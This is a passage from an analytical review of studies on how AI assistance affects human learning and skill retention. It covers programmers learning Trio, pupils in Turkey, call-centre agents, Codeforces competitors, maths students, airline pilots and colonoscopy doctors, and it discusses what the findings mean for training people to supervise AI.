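The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a random programmer from the group without AI would outscore a random one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The gap is statistically significant, but with 26 people in each group, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to seven. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

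The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors while working, with a median of three compared with one for the AI group. Some of these errors came from Trio itself. For example, Python gives a warning when a program calls one of Trio's functions but never waits for it to run, and fixing this requires understanding a concept that was also on the quiz. This is close to what Bainbridge meant by practice with feedback. But the researchers' preregistered plan didn't include the breakdown by question type, and they didn't randomise how many errors people met, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

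More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, although Anthropic, where the two researchers carried out the study, describes them as mostly junior. They were new to Trio but not to programming. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that experienced people can also fail to learn something new when AI does it for them. The trial provides much less evidence about people who are learning to program from scratch.

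Accounts of the study usually say that the group with AI scored "17% lower". This means 17 percentage points, not 17% of the other group's score, since Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The figure is slightly too high. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, which fits the chart in Anthropic's account, where the group without AI averages about 65%. Relative to that average, the group with AI scored nearly a quarter lower.

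### How the programmers used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
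| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the assistant repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the twelve in the last three rows averaged 33%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap doesn't show that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things. Someone who already half understands this kind of programming may need only a conceptual question or two, while someone who is lost keeps pasting in error messages and would probably have done badly on the quiz without AI too. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect.

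The table is evidence against the idea that learning depends on time spent on the task. The lowest-scoring group took the longest, and some of them sent as many as 15 queries, but they relied on the assistant to find the faults. Among people who used the assistant's code, those who typed it out by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. So if people learn from hands-on practice, that practice has to involve working something out.

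The trial's conditions may have encouraged participants to hand work over to the AI. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as they could. One AI user wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy", and several wished they had paid more attention to the library. An associate with a deadline is in a similar position, but a student revising for an exam has more reason to learn.

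The researchers also struggled to keep participants from using AI in the pilot studies. In the first, 35% of those who weren't supposed to use it did so anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and the researchers moved to a different recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. A firm that wants its trainees to practise without AI may have the same trouble.

### Hints instead of answers

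Researchers have to choose the type of help learners get to find out whether it matters. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial covered about fifty classes and roughly 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum, according to PsyPost. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help.

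KQED reports that the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others had a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a version of the same chatbot that was instructed to guide pupils with hints rather than give them the answer. The researchers wrote those instructions with input from teachers.

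With the plain chatbot, practice grades were 48% higher than without AI, but exam grades were 17% lower. With the hints version, practice grades were 127% higher and exam grades showed no detectable loss. These figures are relative changes, not percentage points, so the match between the 17% loss and the loss in the Trio study is a coincidence.

Both AI groups were far ahead in the practice sessions, but the plain chatbot group fell behind in the exam. The group given hints more than doubled its practice grades without any clear benefit in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have overestimated how much both groups had learned. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The hints largely prevented the harm, but the trial gives no reason to think that pupils learned more with them than they would have from a textbook.

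The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, so there were only about fifty classes to compare, and one unusually good teacher could affect twenty pupils' grades. The two chatbots also differed in more than whether they gave answers. The teachers' input may have made the hints version more accurate or easier to follow, which could have helped pupils even if that version had sometimes given the answer away.

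AI companies now offer similar learning modes, and OpenAI has tested its own, study mode, in a randomised trial. Students with access to study mode did slightly better than the control group in a neuroscience exam, but the difference could have been due to chance. The estimate covers everyone who was offered the tool, including students who hardly used it, so it may understate the effect on those who use it properly.

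### Trials that found losses

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review by Fan (2026), reports two more trials in which AI users did worse later. In several experiments with 1,222 adults, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people performed better while they had AI, but about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they no longer had it. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. According to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), the tasks involved mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, and AI also made people less persistent.

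Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, a much longer delay than in most trials. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied in traditional ways. This loss is more worrying than one measured within minutes because it was still there after six weeks.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave three short programming tasks in C to computer science students who were taking or had just finished their first course. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could use Google without AI. The 55 students in the final analysis answered questions about the tasks from memory, immediately afterward and again two days later.

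The students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on their code, compared with 69% for the others. But they remembered less, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterward and 39% against 52% two days later. Both groups forgot very little over those two days, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. On average, they regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the other group.

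The memory test covered details of the submitted programs as well as general concepts. A supervisor can look up what a program does, so failing to remember it doesn't mean she would miss an error in it. Not remembering may still slow her down if she has to work out why the program failed.

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues produced a weaker result. Its 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in the right order. They took a test, practised for 20 minutes, and took another test. Some had no help during practice. The others had a simulated AI that was always right, and could have it reveal the position of one object whenever they liked in exchange for either a small or a large number of points.

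Between the two tests, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive AI help and 1.32 for people with cheap AI help. Even the largest difference, between cheap help and none, was significant only by a lenient standard. In the final test, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had help. Of the 82 participants with access to the AI, 33 never asked it for anything, which makes any effect of access harder to detect.

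### Trials that found gains

The best evidence that ordinary chatbots can help people learn comes from Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in half the computer rooms, where every computer had a ChatGPT account already open, but not in the other half. Supervisors watched to make sure students followed the rules.

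In a short test immediately afterwards, without AI, students from the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. The test had five multiple-choice questions, so the gain was about a third of a question. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, about half the original gain. Measured in standard deviations, three quarters of the gain remained, because scores varied less on the second test. The students also wrote a new essay without AI that week, and graders rated the essays of those who had used AI earlier 0.24 standard deviations higher.

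Several things could explain why these students gained while the Trio programmers lost. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and paid them based on how well they did, whereas the programmers were paid a flat fee and told to hurry. The students also learned mostly facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, while the programmers needed to know what to do when their code failed. The most common use of ChatGPT in the AI rooms was to explain concepts, and only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them.

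The researchers kept study time the same to measure how much students learn per hour. At work, saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI, and an associate could spend that time on more contracts. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025) found that students finished one assignment in about 8 minutes with ChatGPT and 40 minutes without it, with mixed results on short tests of concepts. The study had only 27 students and didn't assign them randomly, so it is weak evidence about learning. But if AI saves that much time, an associate could see five times as many contracts and learn more in a month even if she learned less from each one. In the Trio study, the programmers with AI took about as long as the others, so they had no extra time to make up for learning less.

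Other trials had AI teach or give feedback without letting it do the task. Kumar and colleagues (2026), whose trial Fan also reviews, had 968 adults practise responding with empathy while AI evaluated and guided their attempts. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured. This is a very large effect, but empathic communication is very different from contract review. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), people who practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no help.

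A law firm could copy Kumar and colleagues' approach by having the associate review a contract first and then using AI to point out what she missed. She would get hands-on practice with immediate feedback, which a busy partner rarely has time to give. The firm would lose most of the time that AI saves, so it would have to treat those hours as training.

Contractor and Reyes cite Autor and colleagues (2026), who found that using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unassisted work but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why the assistant's draft was better than their own. If so, AI would widen the gap between the people who can already supervise it and those who still have to learn.

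### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

Many of these researchers favour the explanation that people learn from a task by planning it, trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, they learn less when AI does this for them, but at least as much as before when it explains, gives hints or comments on their attempts. This explanation fits older research, which found that practice that feels harder often leads to longer-lasting learning.

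Fan points out that nobody has tested this explanation directly. Researchers can control what help a chatbot offers, but not how hard a learner thinks. A pupil given hints can click through them until the answer is obvious, and a programmer given a full solution can still work through it line by line. Fan counts three trials that randomised the type of help and none that randomised the learner's effort.

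The evidence comparing types of help is also thinner than it appears. Besides the trials by Bastani and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, Fan counts one by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback for a semester. Its main result concerns how often students revised their work, not how much they learned. So the case that hints are safer than answers rests mainly on the trial with pupils in Turkey. Fan's review also isn't systematic, since it found studies through targeted searches and other papers' references. It lists 64 participants for the Trio study instead of 52.

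Alsaiari and colleagues' result also suggests that leaving more of the thinking to the learner isn't always better. Students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only reflective questions, and a mixture of the two worked best. Beginners may not know enough to act on a question like "Is your argument convincing?" An associate who has never seen a worthless liability cap probably wouldn't find one just because an AI system prompted her to think harder about page 12.

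When learners choose how to use AI, the effect of that choice is hard to separate from their ability and motivation. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had AI write for them had lost their advantage a week later, while students who used it as a tutor had not. But if about half the 211 students had access and 70% of those used it, the 9% of users who mainly had AI write for them were about seven people. They may also have been the least interested in the topic.

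Wu and colleagues came closer by measuring effort separately from the test. For each puzzle, they recorded the share of time a participant worked alone before asking for help. People who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more, even after accounting for initial ability. How often they asked for help made no difference once the analysis included this measure. This is what the explanation predicts, but persistent people may both wait longer before asking and learn faster for other reasons.

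The different prices for help in that experiment are the closest thing to randomly encouraging some people to work more independently. People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for people with expensive help, and they improved a little less. The experiment was too small to test the explanation properly, with about 40 people in each group and many of them never asking for help. A larger one could do so by changing only the price, or only the waiting time before help becomes available.

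A more precise explanation might be that it matters which part of the thinking AI takes over. The Trio programmers who had AI do their debugging scored worst on a quiz that included debugging, whereas the students who had ChatGPT help with their essays were mostly tested on facts. On this view, an associate could safely let AI format her notes or draft her emails, but not look for the risky clauses. The students' second essays fit this explanation less well. Those who had used AI spent slightly less of their time writing in the first session, yet wrote better essays without it a week later.

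### What a quiz can show about future supervisors

These trials are short compared with the years it takes to become an expert. Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour and say that skills ideally form over months or years. A small loss per task could add up if every new task builds on the last. It could also disappear if people who use AI every day learn when to rely on it, or if programmers pick up a concept they skipped when it causes trouble later. No trial described here followed people long enough to show which happens.

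Many participants were students, and even the professional programmers in the Trio study didn't need the library for their jobs. Small samples are a problem across this field. Fan cites a review by Liang and colleagues (2026) of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards for statistical power. Small studies are more likely to be published when they happen to find a large effect, so the true effects, good or bad, may be smaller than those in the best-known papers.

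The AI systems in these trials are also old. The pupils in Turkey used GPT-4 in 2023, and the Trio programmers used a chat assistant rather than an agent that edits and runs code on its own. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines many studies, found no significant difference between those that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. But both are chatbots, so the comparison doesn't cover learning with agents. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from agents because agents require even less of the user. That seems likely for people who delegate anyway, but a more capable system may also be a better tutor for people who ask it questions.

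Hardly any of these trials tested whether people catch errors, which is their biggest gap as evidence about supervision. The debugging questions about Trio come closest, but participants knew there was a bug to find, while a supervisor usually doesn't know whether there is one. A supervisor also has her usual tools, including other AI systems, while the participants had to answer from memory. If they could have looked things up, the programmers who scored 50% might have done as well as the others, or they might still have done much worse because they didn't know what to look up.

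The trials support one part of the third premise, that people often learn less when AI does the work they would have practised on. They don't support the claim that people have to practise in a junior job. The programmers without AI learned Trio from a short tutorial, and the pupils in Turkey learned from exercises, so neither group was producing work that anyone needed. If half an hour of such practice teaches something that AI users miss, a profession may be able to train supervisors on made-up work, as long as the trainees do it themselves.

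## Workplace and platform records of skill after AI use

Records that cover months or years could show whether losses like those in the trials last. AI companies have such records, but Fan points out that they show what people asked for and received, not what those people could later do alone. Anthropic classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as direct, meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Some of those students may have studied the answer carefully afterwards.

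Three studies avoid this problem because their participants sometimes had to work without AI. In one, the AI software crashed, and in the other two, contest rules or exam supervisors prevented its use.

### Call-centre agents during software outages

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The company gave some of the agents an AI assistant, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during chats and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore each suggestion.

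With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36% and the most skilled fifth gained nothing. New agents who had AI from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that level. But the agents with AI were using it when their performance was measured, so they could have achieved these results by copying its suggestions without learning anything.

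The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The economists compared the length of agents' chats during major outages with the length of their chats before they had the assistant. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than they had been before, but those who had used it for three months were faster. This suggests that the longer-term users had learned from the assistant and weren't only copying it, since copying alone would not have made them faster during an outage.

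This improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access. They had gained ordinary work experience too, so experience alone doesn't explain the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers reacted. But the agents who followed the suggestions may also have been keener to learn in general.

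The outage test has other weaknesses. The economists had no record of whether each chat solved the problem, so they could measure only how long it took. A shorter chat might mean a better diagnosis, or an agent who gave up sooner. The estimates are also noisy. They imply that chats were 15–25% shorter during outages, but only 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working. Agents probably didn't work better without the assistant, so they may have had easier chats during the outages.

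An outage also didn't affect everyone. It might hit agents who logged in after the crash but not those already signed in, so some chats in these periods may have included AI suggestions. That could make agents look faster than they were, but it doesn't easily explain why their advantage grew over the months. An agent who loses the assistant for an hour can also still remember what it suggested that morning, and the test can't measure how much she would remember after a month without it.

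NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* treats the outages as a natural experiment on whether the assistant deskilled the workforce, and suggests that it didn't. That conclusion is reasonable for the typical agent's speed, but concluding that agents became better at diagnosing problems is a much bigger step.

### Programmers who practise with AI and compete without it

Competitive programming is a more demanding test, because contestants must find the faults in their own code. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Both finals forbid AI and normally take place in person under supervision.

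Yao had no record of who used AI, so inferred it from how people practised. The signs were solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and retrying less often within half an hour of a failure. Someone who submits AI-written code will often succeed at once, but may not be able to fix the code quickly when it fails.

A programmer can have AI write the solution instead of practising, or have it explain and check while she does the work herself. Both uses could leave the same pattern in the records, so Yao relied on the contests to separate them. The qualifying rounds also forbid AI, so people who had let it do their practice would rarely get through. On this reasoning, the finalists who practised with AI had mostly used it alongside their own work. Fan summarises the result as a difference between the two kinds of user, but Yao compared finalists with everyone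 else.

Among the 5,283 active users who hadn't reached a final, those who relied more on AI in practice improved less. An increase of one standard deviation in AI-reliant practice went with about 18 fewer rating points gained after ChatGPT's release, when the average user gained 300. This shortfall was larger for people who had started competing more recently. It was about 6 points for those who started before 2019, which could easily be chance, 16 for those who started between 2019 and mid-2021, and 34 for those who started later, when AI coding tools were available. Among the 1,407 active finalists, the relationship was not significant, regardless of when they had started.

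At the university finals, recent starters whose practice had moved further towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher. A typical-sized shift went with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with people who had started before 2019. The recent starters' teams solved 4.8 problems on average. The analysis includes only 67 recent starters, each of whom shared a score with two teammates, and the result isn't statistically significant under the strictest method Yao tried.

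A three-month randomised trial of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people use AI in two different ways. Junior lawyers who had been given AI did no better on average in later unassisted work, but Yao reports that their scores were more often either poor or good than those of juniors who hadn't. An average effect of zero could therefore reflect some people learning faster and others learning less.

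### What the qualifying rounds hide

Suppose 100 programmers let AI do most of their practice. Ninety never become good enough to qualify for the final, and ten are so talented that they qualify anyway. A researcher who looks only at finalists sees ten strong programmers who relied on AI, and no sign of harm. So the finalists' results can't show that practicing this way is safe, or even that these ten used AI well. Finalists may also have had coaches and carefully chosen exercises that made up for whatever they missed.

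Finalists were also more likely than other users to drop out of the sample (43% compared with 34%), probably because many stop practising on the site after their contest year. When Yao included people who had practised very little after ChatGPT's release, finalists whose practice relied more on AI also gained less, and the difference between them and other users was no longer statistically significant.

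The evidence of harm among the other users is also uncertain. Their ratings come from unsupervised contests on Codeforces. The site banned AI from those contests in September 2024 but can't enforce the ban, so a rating may include some assisted performance. When Yao looked at changes in each person's own practice, users who moved further towards the AI pattern gained no less than the others. If AI-reliant practice holds people back, they should have gained less. The shortfall may partly reflect the kind of people who practise this way.

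The pattern may not reliably indicate AI use. Practice didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the gap between recent and early starters was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first attempt. Yao considers the comparison between finalists and other users suggestive and doesn't claim to have shown that AI erodes skill.

The study also leaves open how a test without AI would affect a profession. If a law firm required associates to pass one before they could supervise AI, some might practise more to prepare, and the test would help create expertise. But if associates practised as before, it would only identify the few who already had the skill, and the firm could still run short of supervisors.

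### Maths students with and without supervision

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online math-learning platform. They had no direct information on AI use either, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and get the answer in seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students use AI to avoid work, they should spend less time than before on word problems but about the same time on graph problems.

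The data cover 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students, and 9% among middle-school students. It didn't measurably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably had less access to chatbots.

Students who spend less time studying don't necessarily learn less, so Rismanchian and colleagues looked for evidence of learning in a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. Students usually take the test once at home, practise on the platform, and then take it again, either at a supervised centre or unsupervised. The researchers used only questions that the software had chosen at random, because it picks most of the others to suit the student's level.

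The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% would do so on supervised tests and 74% on unsupervised ones. A college that saw only the unsupervised results would think its students were getting better at word problems.

The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, not millions, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers studied different groups of people on the learning platform and on the test, so they couldn't tell whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who did badly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

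Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can identify that predicts the whole pattern, including the opposite results on supervised and unsupervised tests. But the results could have separate causes. Chatbot use during unsupervised tests would raise those scores, whatever students had learned. Supervised scores could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading, which would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs. The placement data also begin in mid-2020, so most of the period before ChatGPT falls within the pandemic. AI is still a plausible cause of the supervised decline, especially since the trial with pupils in Turkey found a similar loss. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that students changed how they study.

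AI use may also disrupt the platform's teaching. ALEKS selects a student's next topics based on her earlier answers, so if a chatbot supplied those answers, the platform may overestimate what she knows.

### Why the call centre points the other way

The table compares the three studies.

| | Call centre | Codeforces | Maths platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of AI use | Records of who had the assistant | Inferred from practice patterns | Inferred from the type of problem |
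| Best measure of unassisted skill | Length of chats during outages | Team scores at supervised finals | Answers on supervised tests |
| Result on that measure | Faster after months of use | Slightly better for recent starters with more AI-reliant practice | Worse on problems a chatbot can solve |

The call centre data include the best information on AI use but the weakest measure of skill. This may explain some of the disagreement, because an agent can get faster by remembering useful phrases. But there are also good reasons to think that agents did learn more from their assistant than students learn from having a chatbot solve their homework.

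The agents' tasks were narrow. Two topics, payroll and account access, made up half of all chats, and sixteen topics covered more than 90%. An agent who learned a good answer could probably use it again the same day. Contract review is less repetitive, so an associate might wait months to use what she learned about an unusual clause.

The advice also came indirectly from the best agents, because the assistant's developers trained it on past conversations and marked which ones involved top performers. Top performers often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and novices can pick up this habit from the suggested replies. Before the assistant, agents got brief weekly coaching from managers who often just told them to work faster. The assistant therefore added to weak coaching, whereas a chatbot that solves a maths problem replaces the student's own practice.

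The agents still had to answer the customer. They followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, saw how customers responded, and handled many chats in which it offered none. Chess players kept a similar role when they started training with computers, because the computer replaced the opponent and the player still had to choose every move. Yao reports that Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found this training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

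The call-centre result is therefore a poor guide to a law firm where AI reads the contract and the associate approves the list it produces. A closer equivalent would be a system that learned from the partner's past reviews and suggested comments while the associate read the contract herself. She would still be doing junior work, with AI's help, and the call-centre study gives some reason to think she could learn from it.

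The study gives less reason to think that a worker would learn to catch the system's mistakes. The most skilled agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though having it slightly lowered the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction. People learning to supervise an assistant should get better at rejecting suggestions that make their work worse, but these agents apparently didn't. Developers also use the best agents' chats to train later versions of the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that quality fell among top agents.

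## Skill loss among practising pilots and doctors

The best agents at the call centre already knew their job when they got the AI assistant. Researchers have also tested airline pilots and doctors who learned to work by hand before they relied on automation. These studies are about skill loss, and none included beginners who had automation from the start.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight computer that follows a stored route. But all had originally trained to fly without an autopilot and to navigate by radio beacon. In a NASA simulator, they flew into Memphis, where most had never been, while the researchers switched off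 different parts of the automation. A copilot carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and from 11 and 7 of 48 in two hand-flown conditions. This difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

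Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots still practised navigating by beacon, and only one got through the whole exercise without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then didn't descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

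Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments, and then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
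| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't compare the faulty instrument with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. A supervisor of AI could likewise sense that an answer is wrong without being able to find out why.

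Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' past training rather than measuring it. The inference is reasonable for navigation, which all 16 had practised extensively. It's less certain for faulty instruments, because three pilots didn't report much early training with them and others may never have been good at diagnosing them.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. But easily distracted people might make more errors anyway, and 16 pilots are too few for a firm conclusion.

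### Where Bainbridge was right

Bainbridge expected monitoring to erode both manual skill and knowledge of the process. The simulator results fit her prediction about knowledge, but the pilots' hand-flying held up better than she expected. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment with the same pattern, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, but became much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. This experiment is better evidence of how fast skills decay, because the researchers knew how good the pilots had been before the break. However, those pilots stopped flying completely, whereas a pilot who monitors a computer still gets some practice.

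Studies that measure hand-flying more finely than in steps of 10 knots or 300 feet do find that the skill deteriorates. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had airline pilots fly a landing approach with one engine out. The pilots' performance depended more on how much they had recently flown by hand than on their total experience. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that long-haul pilots, who make two or three landings a month, kept less closely to the correct landing path than short-haul pilots, who make 16 or 17. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

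Bainbridge was right that manual skill decays, but she went too far in suggesting that an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a novice. These pilots were rusty, and if recent practice matters more than total experience, some regular hand-flying would probably restore much of their lost skill. Neither study gave rusty pilots extra practice to test this. Airlines also don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

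It's less clear that practice restores the ability to diagnose faults. In the 747 simulator, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's refresher training did no better than those who hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

To find the worthless liability cap, a law partner has to remember how clauses affect each other and check page 12 against page 50. This doesn't use hand-eye skill, so it is closer to the navigation and cross-checking that the pilots did badly than to the hand-flying they did well.

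### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Newer systems use AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

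*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors, with nearly 28 years of experience on average, at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

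The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss among doctors who use AI.

Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of centres without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the doctors may have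 been more tired or had less time for each patient. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could have helped to test this.

The patients were also slightly younger after AI was introduced, which would lower the detection rate, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. Accounting for age and sex left the estimated effect almost unchanged. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

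The results with AI also make skill loss a less convincing explanation. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. But the doctors may instead have lost so much skill that AI only partly made up for it.

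The doctors also kept practising without AI. They did at least 648 colonoscopies without it in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they can hardly have lost their skill through lack of use. If AI caused the decline, it probably changed how they looked at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who are used to AI may become less focused and feel less responsible when the AI is off. That would be a problem of attention, and practice without AI might not fix it, since these doctors were already doing plenty of it.

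The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change within the margin of error. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. The doctors showed no sign of missing more of the advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

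In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. In their letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors using AI may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They argued that this shift is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

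### Studies that found no decline

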